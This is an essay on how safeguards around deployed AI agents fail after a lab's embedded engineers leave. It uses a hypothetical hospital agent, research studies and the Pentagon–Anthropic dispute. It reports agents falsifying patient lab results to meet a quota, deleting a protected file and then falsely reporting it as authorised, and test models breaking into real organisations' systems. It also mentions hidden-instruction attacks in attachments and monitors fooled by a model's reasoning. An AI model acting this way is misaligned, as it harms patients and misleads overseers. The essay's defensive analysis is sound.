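The hospital's doctors want the agent to read referral letters, but it can't open attachments. The IT staff find the setting that controls this but no explanation for why it's off, so it looks like a feature nobody got round to switching on. They switch it on and try ten letters, and it works. A and B knew that a letter could contain hidden instructions, but testing ten ordinary letters wouldn't reveal that risk.

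A model that gives safe answers can still take unsafe actions once it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models that could only write text with the same models given the ability to make transfers. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules, but with tools it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of the ordinary scenarios and 85% of the ambiguous ones. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

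One of the simulated jobs designed by Li and colleagues shows how much can depend on a single permission. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, and its prompt told it to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. The other 25 had a lab result just above the limit. The agent could edit the records as well as read them. It decided without evidence that the 25 results were probably data entry errors and replaced them with lower ones. With read-only access, it could still have invited ineligible patients, but it could not have falsified their records.

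### New users and new data

Suppose the hospital lets patients write to the agent in Spanish. The sixty phrases that always send a message to a nurse are in English, so a message in Spanish never matches them. The change still looks like a success because the agent's Spanish is excellent. The staff could translate the list, but Spanish speakers may play down their symptoms in other ways, so A would have collected new test messages instead.

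A new task can have a similar effect, even if the agent uses the same tools. Li and colleagues compared two jobs in which an agent had to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. 66.7% of runs involved a violation when the report was for a journal submission, compared with 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. The researchers suspect that the models responded to differences in perceived risks and expectations, but they didn't test this. A customer that has checked an agent in one department should therefore be wary of assuming it will behave the same way in another.

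The agent also produces new data itself if it can look up how it handled earlier cases. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), researchers showed agents one earlier case that had been handled correctly, then gave them an item they weren't allowed to release. Every model tested became less safe. For one of them, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 attempts. A countermeasure eliminated that model's violations, but somebody has to know that the model needs one. These models were made for phones and similar devices, so the effect may be weaker in the larger models that labs provide. At the hospital, an agent that had properly discussed one patient's test result after the doctor's call might then discuss another patient's result before the doctor has called.

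The hospital may also want to train its model further, perhaps on its own old messages. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the training data are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work going back to 2023 in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a small Llama model's refusal rate in safety tests fell to between 62% and 67% after standard training on medical questions.

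*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from giving models medical training. Several medical models were less safe than the models they came from, though one, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. An embedded engineer would probably know to repeat the safety tests after such training, whereas the hospital's staff might only notice that the model knows more medicine.

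### An ignored alert

The rate limit of 200 messages an hour becomes a nuisance when the hospital starts sending appointment reminders. Every Monday morning the agent reaches the limit, the IT staff get an alert, and some reminders go out late. Nothing bad ever follows, so the staff raise the limit to 5,000 and the alerts stop.

Months later, a fault makes the agent send wrong appointment times for 90 minutes before anyone notices. The old limit would have held it to 300 messages, but the new one allows 7,500. Even a perfect handover wouldn't have prevented this, because A and B didn't know the limit was a safeguard.

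The engineer who left would often have known which alerts to take seriously. Some monitoring systems compare an agent's behaviour with a record of how it normally behaves. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a new model can make that record meaningless, which leads to false alarms or "a false sense of coverage". The engineer who set up the monitor would know to make a new record after a model update. A successor who sees twenty false alarms in a week may make the monitor less sensitive instead.

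People also dismiss correct alerts even when no one has left. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that looked for flaws in the simulated tasks the company uses to train its models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. If this happens at an AI lab, it will probably also happen in an IT department with less experience of such alerts.

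### An incident nobody can diagnose

Three patients arrive at a clinic that is closed for the afternoon. The IT staff check the agent's records and find that it booked only times that the calendar listed as free. B would have known at once that the calendar feed runs a day late. The staff suspect the model instead and add a line to the prompt telling the agent to check the opening hours twice, which doesn't help because both checks use the same outdated calendar.

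Rerunning the agent may not help, because the same prompt can produce different behavior. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude models, database code passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that the provider had made a change customers couldn't see. Random variation could also explain the failure, and a customer usually can't tell which was the cause.

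The agent's own explanation may be wrong as well. In the study of correct precedents, one agent deleted a file that it had to keep for legal reasons, then reported that there was no conflict because the legal department had released the file. An investigator with only the agent's record would conclude that the deletion was authorised. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most models answered that the restricted item was allowed. These models seem to have misjudged the item, so asking them to explain themselves wouldn't reveal the mistake.

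### Tests with an open internet connection

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had relied on a false assumption about their setup. The tests, built by an outside partner, measured how well Claude models could hack into simulated computers. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic reported in September that models had broken into the systems of real organisations in four incidents.

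Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the company and its partner. Neither knew about it until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, although checking the connection before the tests began would have helped reveal it. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration.

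These weren't customer deployments, and Anthropic doesn't mention anyone leaving. Two organisations missed the problem while they were still working together. After a handover, the hospital's staff and the lab might likewise each assume that the other has blocked something.

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every test. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to access the internet, for example, instead of claiming that it has no access. At the hospital, if A had written "you cannot open attachments" in the prompt, the sentence would have become false when the IT staff changed the permission. The instruction "do not open attachments" would still have applied, and might have led the staff to ask why it was there.

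Diagnosing the incidents was also difficult. In July Anthropic thought the main problem was operational, and that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with bias. The company said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the most worrying incident, because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic could rerun the models from any point in an incident and examine their internal workings, which a hospital using a lab's model generally can't do.

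### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The largest known case of a customer having to replace a model began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had six months to phase it out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The order followed a dispute over restrictions on military use. That dispute was still in court in September, when *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reported a ruling for the government.

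Formally, this was a handover between vendors. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that the defence secretary gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that Anthropic's chief executive promised to help make the transition smooth.

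People who knew the systems disagreed about how hard it would be to replace Claude at the Pentagon. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models was simple. But the Pentagon also had to certify the replacement as secure. One contractor told Air Force Times that recertification could take months, and the head of a security firm said it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

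The software around the model was another obstacle. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and choosing targets, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel. Others put off the change, partly because they were still using Claude to automate their work. One agency's chief information officer was betting that the two sides would reach an agreement before the deadline.

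By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, said in September that about 90% of the work had moved, that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the transition had "been great". In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had originally planned to finish the transition by the end of August, but Claude was part of several systems, according to a Korean summary of the BBC's report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

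The move therefore took much less than the 12 to 18 months the security executive had thought it might take. This suggests a customer with enough money and urgency can replace a model fairly quickly, even in very sensitive systems. But Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and had an incentive to describe the change as a success. He also judged it by speed and by how much users liked the new models.

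Most of the reporting similarly covers function and cost and contains very little about safeguards. It doesn't establish whether anyone retested Maven's prompts for dangerous mistakes or adjusted the rules for human review to suit the new models. The work is classified, so the Pentagon may have done both without disclosing it.

Scientific American comes closest to addressing safeguards. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that people might trust the new model too readily at first. Claude's users had learned through months of trial and error which of its outputs needed a second look. With a different model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. At the hospital, the model stays and the people who know its weaknesses leave, but the reviewers there also end up looking for the wrong things.

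At the Pentagon, Claude couldn't launch weapons, and Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Replacing an independent agent's model could be riskier than replacing a chatbot's, because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake when an agent acts on its own.

Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several makes it easier to drop one, but users then have to learn the weaknesses of each.

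### A model that disappears for 19 days

Other customers may have no time to plan. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

If the hospital's agent had used one of these models, the IT staff would have had to switch the agent off or find another model immediately. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that going back to an older model can cause many more regressions than the original upgrade did, so the previous version could be a risky replacement even though the hospital already knew it. Someone may also have changed the prompt since then to suit the newer model.

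The hospital would then have had to decide whether to switch back in July. Switching back would have been its second model change in 19 days. The staff might not have checked the restored model because they had used it before, even though they might have edited the prompt in the meantime.

### Why failures may stay unseen

None of the incidents Anthropic describes, and none of the reports on the Pentagon, involves a safeguard that failed because embedded engineers had left a customer, so they give no direct evidence of how often this happens. Such failures may be rare, but they would also be easy to miss. AI labs have employed embedded engineers in large numbers only since about 2025, so many may still be working with their first customers. A customer that has such a failure may prefer to settle it privately with the lab.

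The people affected may not notice either. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that problems after a model update can go undetected until users complain. A patient who reads that swelling is normal has no reason to complain until the swelling gets worse, and even then may not know that a nurse should have seen the message. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations that its models had broken into in the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had noticed the break-in.

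Serious failures can also be hard to find in the records. Those three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Somebody who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic used AI to search its records and still missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August. Nobody at the hospital now reads a sample of the weekend's conversations every Monday, as A did.

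Even if the hospital finds a failure, staff may not connect it to A's departure. If a patient with chest pain gets an automatic reply because somebody raised the urgency threshold to 0.5, investigators will probably blame the filter or the person who changed the setting. They could blame the handover only if they knew that A had a reason for choosing 0.35.

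## When the engineers' presence is itself a safeguard

Even if A had written down every reason before leaving and the hospital's staff had learned them all, the hospital would still have lost someone who watched for danger and could act on it. A used to read the weekend's conversations every Monday. If something looked dangerous, A could refuse to widen a permission or phone a colleague at the lab who worked on the model.

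An embedded engineer supplies the knowledge to recognise a problem, time spent watching how people use the system, and the standing to object and have somebody act on it. That standing may come from a job title, a contract or knowing whom to call. Documents and training can pass on only the knowledge. To replace the rest, the hospital has to give somebody else time and standing.

A rough calculation shows why this matters:

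chance of stopping a problem = chance of seeing it × chance of recognising it × chance that an objection works

Suppose A sees a quarter of the agent's dangerous replies, recognises 90% of those, and gets 80% of the recognised problems fixed. A stops 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 18% of all dangerous replies. A trains a nurse to recognise them equally well, but the nurse has time to read only a fifth as many conversations. The nurse would therefore stop 3.6%, and training them to recognise every dangerous reply they see would raise that only to 4%.

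### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI has publicly listed its engineers' presence among the protections for a deployment. On 27 February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified work at the Pentagon, officially the US Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three uses OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. To enforce these limits, OpenAI relies partly on "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers helping the government" (cleared staff have been vetted for access to classified information), with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

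The agreement has three other layers of protection, which would hold up differently if OpenAI withdrew the engineers.

| Layer | What it provides | Without the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | The models run on cloud servers and not on devices in the field | Works as before |
| Safety stack | OpenAI supplies safety-trained models, and runs and updates classifiers that check their use | Keeps running, but OpenAI may understand less of what it flags |
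| Contract | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a right to terminate | Stays in force, but somebody has to notice a breach |

The cloud-only rule depends least on people. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. But a model in the cloud can still help people choose targets, which is one of the uses of Palantir's Maven.

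The safety stack would lose more. A classifier might spot a request to track a named person, but it may not be able to tell whether the person is American or why the analyst wants to track them. The contract forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, and a single prompt rarely reveals intent. An engineer who knew what the project was for would have a much better chance of judging it. OpenAI couldn't easily ask someone at headquarters instead, unless that person also had a clearance. If it withdrew only the engineers, the cleared researchers might still make some of these judgments.

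Under the contract, the Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", subject to the limits. OpenAI says these limits refer to the laws and policies in force when the contract was signed, so later policy changes wouldn't loosen them. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but that would be a drastic response to a doubtful project. An engineer who raised the problem early might get the project changed instead.

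OpenAI treats its staff mainly as a backup. When it explains why its models won't power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, it first cites the safety stack, the contract and the law, then adds that personnel will be in the loop "for additional assurance". This implies that the main protections would remain if the engineers left. But OpenAI also argues that their presence makes its limits easier to enforce, so it would presumably expect enforcement to be somewhat harder without them.

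### The engineers' unknown powers

In its post, OpenAI doesn't say how many engineers it will send, what they may see, whether they can pause a project, or what happens if they object. The last three matter more than the number of engineers. One engineer with the power to pause a project could be a stronger safeguard than fifty who can only help write prompts, and "in the loop" could describe either arrangement.

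Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei ran a rival company that the Pentagon had just cut off, and he later apologised for the memo, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

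OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement within days. The new terms, which OpenAI published on 2 March, cover surveillance using personal data that the government has bought. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The new terms don't mention the engineers.

The Pentagon has since approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work, separate from the classified deployment, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, based on lawsuit records, that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase wasn't in the final version of the $200 million contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*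 (Direct Message News, 2026). Even so, an engineer sent to help such a customer could easily face requests to weaken a safeguard.

Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon gave it much less ability to monitor use or intervene. According to the California court, the company's only role in deployment was to supply the model. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce its own usage policy. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. This supports OpenAI's claim that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies, at least in Anthropic's case.

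A lab can still learn about some problems without engineers on site. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. But users have much less reason to report a safeguard that lets too much through than one that gets in their way.

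### The Pentagon's case against vendor influence

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which led to Claude's removal, was about how much say a vendor should have over military use of its model. Anthropic wouldn't drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

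This argument applies even if the vendor acts in good faith, because its employees answer to the company, not to the elected government that military commanders answer to. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the bans. A commander under attack might not have time to make that call. Amodei countered that the bans covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

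The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would interfere with operations it disliked, not just object to them. A government lawyer told the California court that the company might "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Commanders can't plan around unpredictable changes in a model's behavior the way they can around a known restriction.

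Giving an embedded engineer the power to stop a system raises a similar concern. The engineer may understand the model very well but know little about the customer's operations, and stopping the system at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. At the hospital, if A switched off the agent on a Sunday because of one bad reply, other patients might be unable to reach anyone. The hospital would have to answer for that, even though A made the decision.

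On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The case depended on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude a product if somebody might "manipulate" it to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority gave these words broad dictionary meanings, so that manipulating could mean skilfully controlling something and denying could mean declining to allow it. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

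Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had similarly said at the May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

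This part of the ruling applies even if a lab has nobody on site. A customer that sends the embedded engineers home to escape the lab's influence will still depend on the lab for model updates and will have fewer people to ask about them.

OpenAI's agreement gives it more continuing influence than Anthropic had, because OpenAI runs the safety stack and keeps its staff involved. The court didn't rule on that agreement, and OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon therefore seems willing to tolerate a vendor's influence when the two sides agree on how the vendor will use it.

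### The dissent and the California ruling

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, she read the law as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. If she is right, a lab would have good reason to tell its embedded engineers not to voice objections.

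A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under an older and narrower law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and hadn't given the company a proper chance to respond.

The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company couldn't access it, alter it or shut it down. Replacing it required a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested first. By the end of the case, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many vendors could try to slip something into an update.

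One of the government's complaints, which bears directly on embedded engineers, was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust. Lin wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions".

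The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts did disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the majority thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's main evidence, which is that Anthropic had advocated for safety restrictions since its founding, but the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and acted against it only when negotiations collapsed.

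In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, but Morse expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, a lab can't be sure how much it can restrict a military customer without risking its contracts.

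### Divided loyalty

Even an engineer with clear authority to object may hesitate to do so. The lab pays embedded engineers to make deployments succeed, and an objection can delay a project they have spent months building, annoy the customer and cost the lab money. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company estimated that the full set of government measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. An engineer who knows that one executive's question helped to justify those measures may decide not to ask another. In a brief to the California court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned, without having measured the effect, that the government's actions could "chill" professional debate.

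For most problems, however, the engineer and the customer want the same thing. A wants the hospital's agent to do well, so A doesn't want it to tell a patient about a tumour by text message. Their interests conflict most when the safest choice is to delay or cancel the launch. The hospital can therefore trust A more to choose a threshold than to decide whether the agent is ready for patients.

OpenAI's agreement may reduce the conflict by assigning safety researchers as well as engineers. A researcher who isn't responsible for delivering a project may find objecting to it easier. But OpenAI employs both, and the researcher may depend on the engineer to find out what is happening on site.

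The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, where they can watch daily work as embedded engineers do, but with more independence. The commission pays them, so their employer doesn't lose a customer when they report a problem. It also limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the staff, though they lose some of their knowledge of the plant when they rotate. Embedded engineers also move on, but their employer still has a financial interest in the deployment.

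The hospital has no such inspector for its agent. A nurse who reports to the head of patient safety could be more independent than A, but would still need A's knowledge to recognise when something was wrong.

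## Methods for keeping safeguards working after a departure

A nurse can take over monitoring the agent from A only if some of A's knowledge stays at the hospital. Some methods of keeping it take A a few minutes per setting, while others take the hospital's staff weeks. Researchers have barely tested these methods on AI deployments, so most of the evidence comes from software development and nuclear power.

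### Recorded reasons

The quickest method is to record the reason for each setting next to the setting itself. For the urgency threshold, A could write: "The threshold is 0.35 because at the default of 0.5 the filter missed patients who played down serious symptoms. Those messages are in the test set. Choose a new value whenever the model changes." This takes about five minutes, and a successor can then find the evidence and know when to revisit the setting.

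Software teams call a longer version of this a decision record, which states what the team decided, why, and what it ruled out. In *Tracybot*, Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) pass on advice from the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey to document the intent behind a decision when making it, because the intent can be hard to recover later. In the week of the test, A still remembers which patients the filter missed, but six months later A may remember only the number.

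Chakrabarti's experiment with AI maintainers is the best evidence that such notes help, although its tasks were tiny.

A note can't contain what its author doesn't know or can't describe, such as exactly how reassuring a reply may be. The reason for the attachment rule is easy to describe but sensitive, so A could put it in a restricted file and leave a pointer to it beside the setting.

Reasons also go out of date. If the hospital fixes its slow calendar feed, B's successor will make unnecessary phone calls because of an old note about the delay. Tracybot, the tool that Albu and colleagues built, marks a decision record as "superseded" once all the code described in the record is gone. That wouldn't help here, because the reason can disappear while the code stays the same.

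### Removal tests

A test set lets a successor check a change without knowing the reason for every setting, but only if it covers the right cases. Staff can check this with a removal test, in which they copy the system, switch off one safeguard in the copy and run the test set. If every test still passes, the safeguard may be useless, another safeguard may be doing the same job, or the test set may lack the case that matters. Programmers use a similar method, called mutation testing, in which they deliberately put errors into a program to see whether its tests detect them.

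The hospital has 20 safety choices, so it needs 20 runs of the test set. The staff can switch off the 17 stored settings in the copy. The other three choices are habits, which the staff test by skipping the task. To skip B's phone call, for example, they give the copy a day-old calendar and see whether it books a patient into a closed clinic. The copy must have no connection to real patients, and somebody should check this instead of assuming it, as Anthropic learned from its hacking tests.

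Suppose the staff switch off the dialysis rule and every test passes. They find that no message in the test set is a request to move a dialysis session, so they add one, and now the test fails whenever the rule is off. If somebody later mistakes the rule for an error and removes it, the test will fail even if nobody remembers why the rule was added.

One safeguard can also hide the loss of another. For example, the message "a little chest pain again, nothing serious" gets an urgency score of 0.44, but it would go to a nurse whatever its score because it contains one of the sixty phrases that always send a message there.

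| Urgency threshold | List of phrases | Does a nurse see the message? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | On | Yes |
| 0.5 (default) | On | Yes, because of the phrase |
| 0.35 | Off | Yes, because of the score |
| 0.5 (default) | Off | No |

Someone who removed one safeguard at a time would conclude that the hospital could do without either. To find such cases, the staff have to switch off each pair of safeguards in turn, which takes 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 runs. Testing every group of three would take another 1,140 runs, so they eventually have to choose which combinations to test.

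Staff also have to repeat each test, because an agent doesn't always respond to the same message in the same way. If removing a safeguard causes a failure in one run out of ten, they need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). That makes 580 runs for the single safeguards and 5,510 for the pairs. Computers can do this overnight if a program can grade the results, but a nurse may have to judge whether a reply is too reassuring.

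A removal test also works poorly for safeguards that detect problems after the fact. If A stops reading the weekend's conversations, the replies in the test set don't change. To check this safeguard, the staff would have to plant some bad replies and see whether anybody found them.

No published study seems to have tried removal tests on a deployment that embedded engineers built. A case in the IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) suggests that a good test can reveal a requirement that people have forgotten. A nuclear plant replaced the electrical equipment that operates its emergency cooling. The manufacturer matched the old equipment's form, fit and function, but nobody had told it how quickly the equipment had to switch to emergency power. The new equipment took more than 140 milliseconds to switch instead of 100, and it failed its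 start-up test. The manufacturer could have supplied parts with the original timing by special order. The plant found the mistake only after it had installed the equipment and impaired a safety system.

### Moving a safeguard to the lab's side

The hospital can avoid part of the handover by having the lab run a safeguard. Suppose the lab builds and runs a filter that scans every customer's attachments for hidden instructions. The hospital's staff then need to know much less about this kind of attack, and the people who maintain the filter don't leave when A does. They also see attacks on many customers, so they may improve the filter faster than a hospital could.

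This works best for problems that customers share. The lab can't be expected to know, for example, that no nurse is on duty after 9 pm. Of the eight choices whose reasons A and B didn't write down, the attachment rule is the clearest candidate. If the hospital is allowed to share its old messages, the lab might also take over part of A's check on model updates by running them through a new model. The lab could supply the urgency filter too, but someone at the hospital would still have to choose the threshold, because the default of 0.5 was wrong for its patients.

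The hospital also gives up some control, because a lab can change its filter without explaining what the change means for safety. Abraham and Bucknall found that most companies' release notes leave out this explanation. If the hospital lets its agent open attachments because the lab's filter protects it, the test set should include a harmless letter with a hidden instruction, and staff could run the tests after every update. Nobody seems to have compared lab-side safeguards with customer-side ones, so it's unclear whether lab-side safeguards fail less often after a departure.

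### Joint work and a judgement test

Joint work is more demanding for the hospital because its staff have to learn while doing their own jobs. Every Monday for two months, a nurse and A could read the weekend's conversations together. At first A would point out the bad replies, and later the nurse would try to spot them before A did. Krancher and Dibbern's finding that engineers learned most from real tasks supports this, as does the experience of the laser builders. But two months may pass without a model update or a serious fault, so the nurse could still be unprepared for either.

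The hospital can use a judgement test to check what its staff have learned. The engineers present a list of proposed changes, and the staff say which are unsafe and why.

| Proposed change | Engineers' answer | Engineers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent move dialysis sessions | Unsafe | It might agree to a dangerous delay |
| Let the agent open attachments | Unsafe | A letter could contain hidden instructions |
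| Let the agent send messages until 11 pm | Unsafe | No nurse is there to see what the patient replies |
| Add a map to appointment reminders | Safe | No safeguard depends on it |
| Raise the rate limit from 200 to 5,000 messages an hour | Safe | The limit only keeps down the bill |

The list of changes that staff are asked to judge needs to include some safe ones, or staff could get full marks by objecting to everything. Staff also need to give reasons, because they can be right for the wrong reason. An IT employee might say that it's unsafe for the agent to move dialysis sessions because the machines have fixed time slots. The answer is right, but the employee would drop the rule once the booking software could find a free machine.

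To learn to judge the agent's replies as A does, the staff could grade 50 old replies that A has already graded. The hospital should count how many of the bad replies each person catches, because overall agreement with A can be misleading. If A marked five as bad, someone who approves all 50 agrees with A 90% of the time without catching any of the five.

The people who will approve changes should take the test, and so should their successors. The engineers won't be there to mark the successors' tests, so they need to leave behind the answers and the reasons for them.

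### A trial absence

In a trial absence, the engineers stay away for a few weeks while they are still under contract. The staff run the agent alone and call the engineers only if a patient might come to harm. They write down each call they make or want to make, which gives them a list of what they still need to learn.

This is the most demanding method, partly because the hospital pays for engineers it isn't using. With a vendor whose engineers stay for 45 days, as Amazon's do, a four-week absence would leave them 17 days on site. There is little direct evidence that the method works. The study of airliner production during strikes comes closest, but those absences weren't planned as tests, and the study measured cost, not safety.

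If nothing goes wrong during a trial absence, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards will keep working after the engineer leaves. If the hospital has to replace its model once a year, a four-week absence at a random time has only about an 8% chance of including the replacement. The hospital could schedule the trial around an update or rehearse an update in a copy of the system. It could also plant problems, such as a change in one clinic's opening hours that hasn't yet reached the calendar.

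The staff may also miss their own mistakes. When A returns, A should read a sample of the conversations from those weeks and look for replies that a nurse should have stopped.

### Why the tests miss the rate limit

The limit of 200 messages an hour isn't one of the 20 safety choices, so a removal test of those choices never switches it off. A removal test of every setting in the system would include it, but the system would still pass, because the test set checks messages one at a time and never comes close to 200 an hour. The limit matters only when something else goes wrong, so to test it, somebody would have to add a fault that sends every patient the wrong appointment time, then count the messages that go out with and without the limit.

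The judgement test could even make matters worse. A and B believe that raising the limit is safe, so they would mark a nurse wrong for objecting. They would discover their mistake only if they listened to the nurse's reason before marking the answer.

Both tests start from safeguards that somebody has already recognised. The staff would be more likely to find the rate limit if they started from possible accidents. The IAEA recommends something like this to nuclear plants that have lost the reasons behind their design. Engineers list accidents and other dangerous events in a table, then work out which safety functions should prevent or limit each one. The hospital's table could include "the agent sends wrong information to many patients at once". Looking for something that would limit the damage would probably lead the staff to the rate limit. They would still have to think of the accident,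 but a mass-mailing mistake is easier to imagine than the hidden purpose of a billing control.

The IAEA also warns that attempts at a "complete" reconstruction will probably fail. Some plants abandoned or drastically reduced their reconstruction projects because they had planned too much. A hospital that can spare two people should start with the accidents that could seriously injure a patient.

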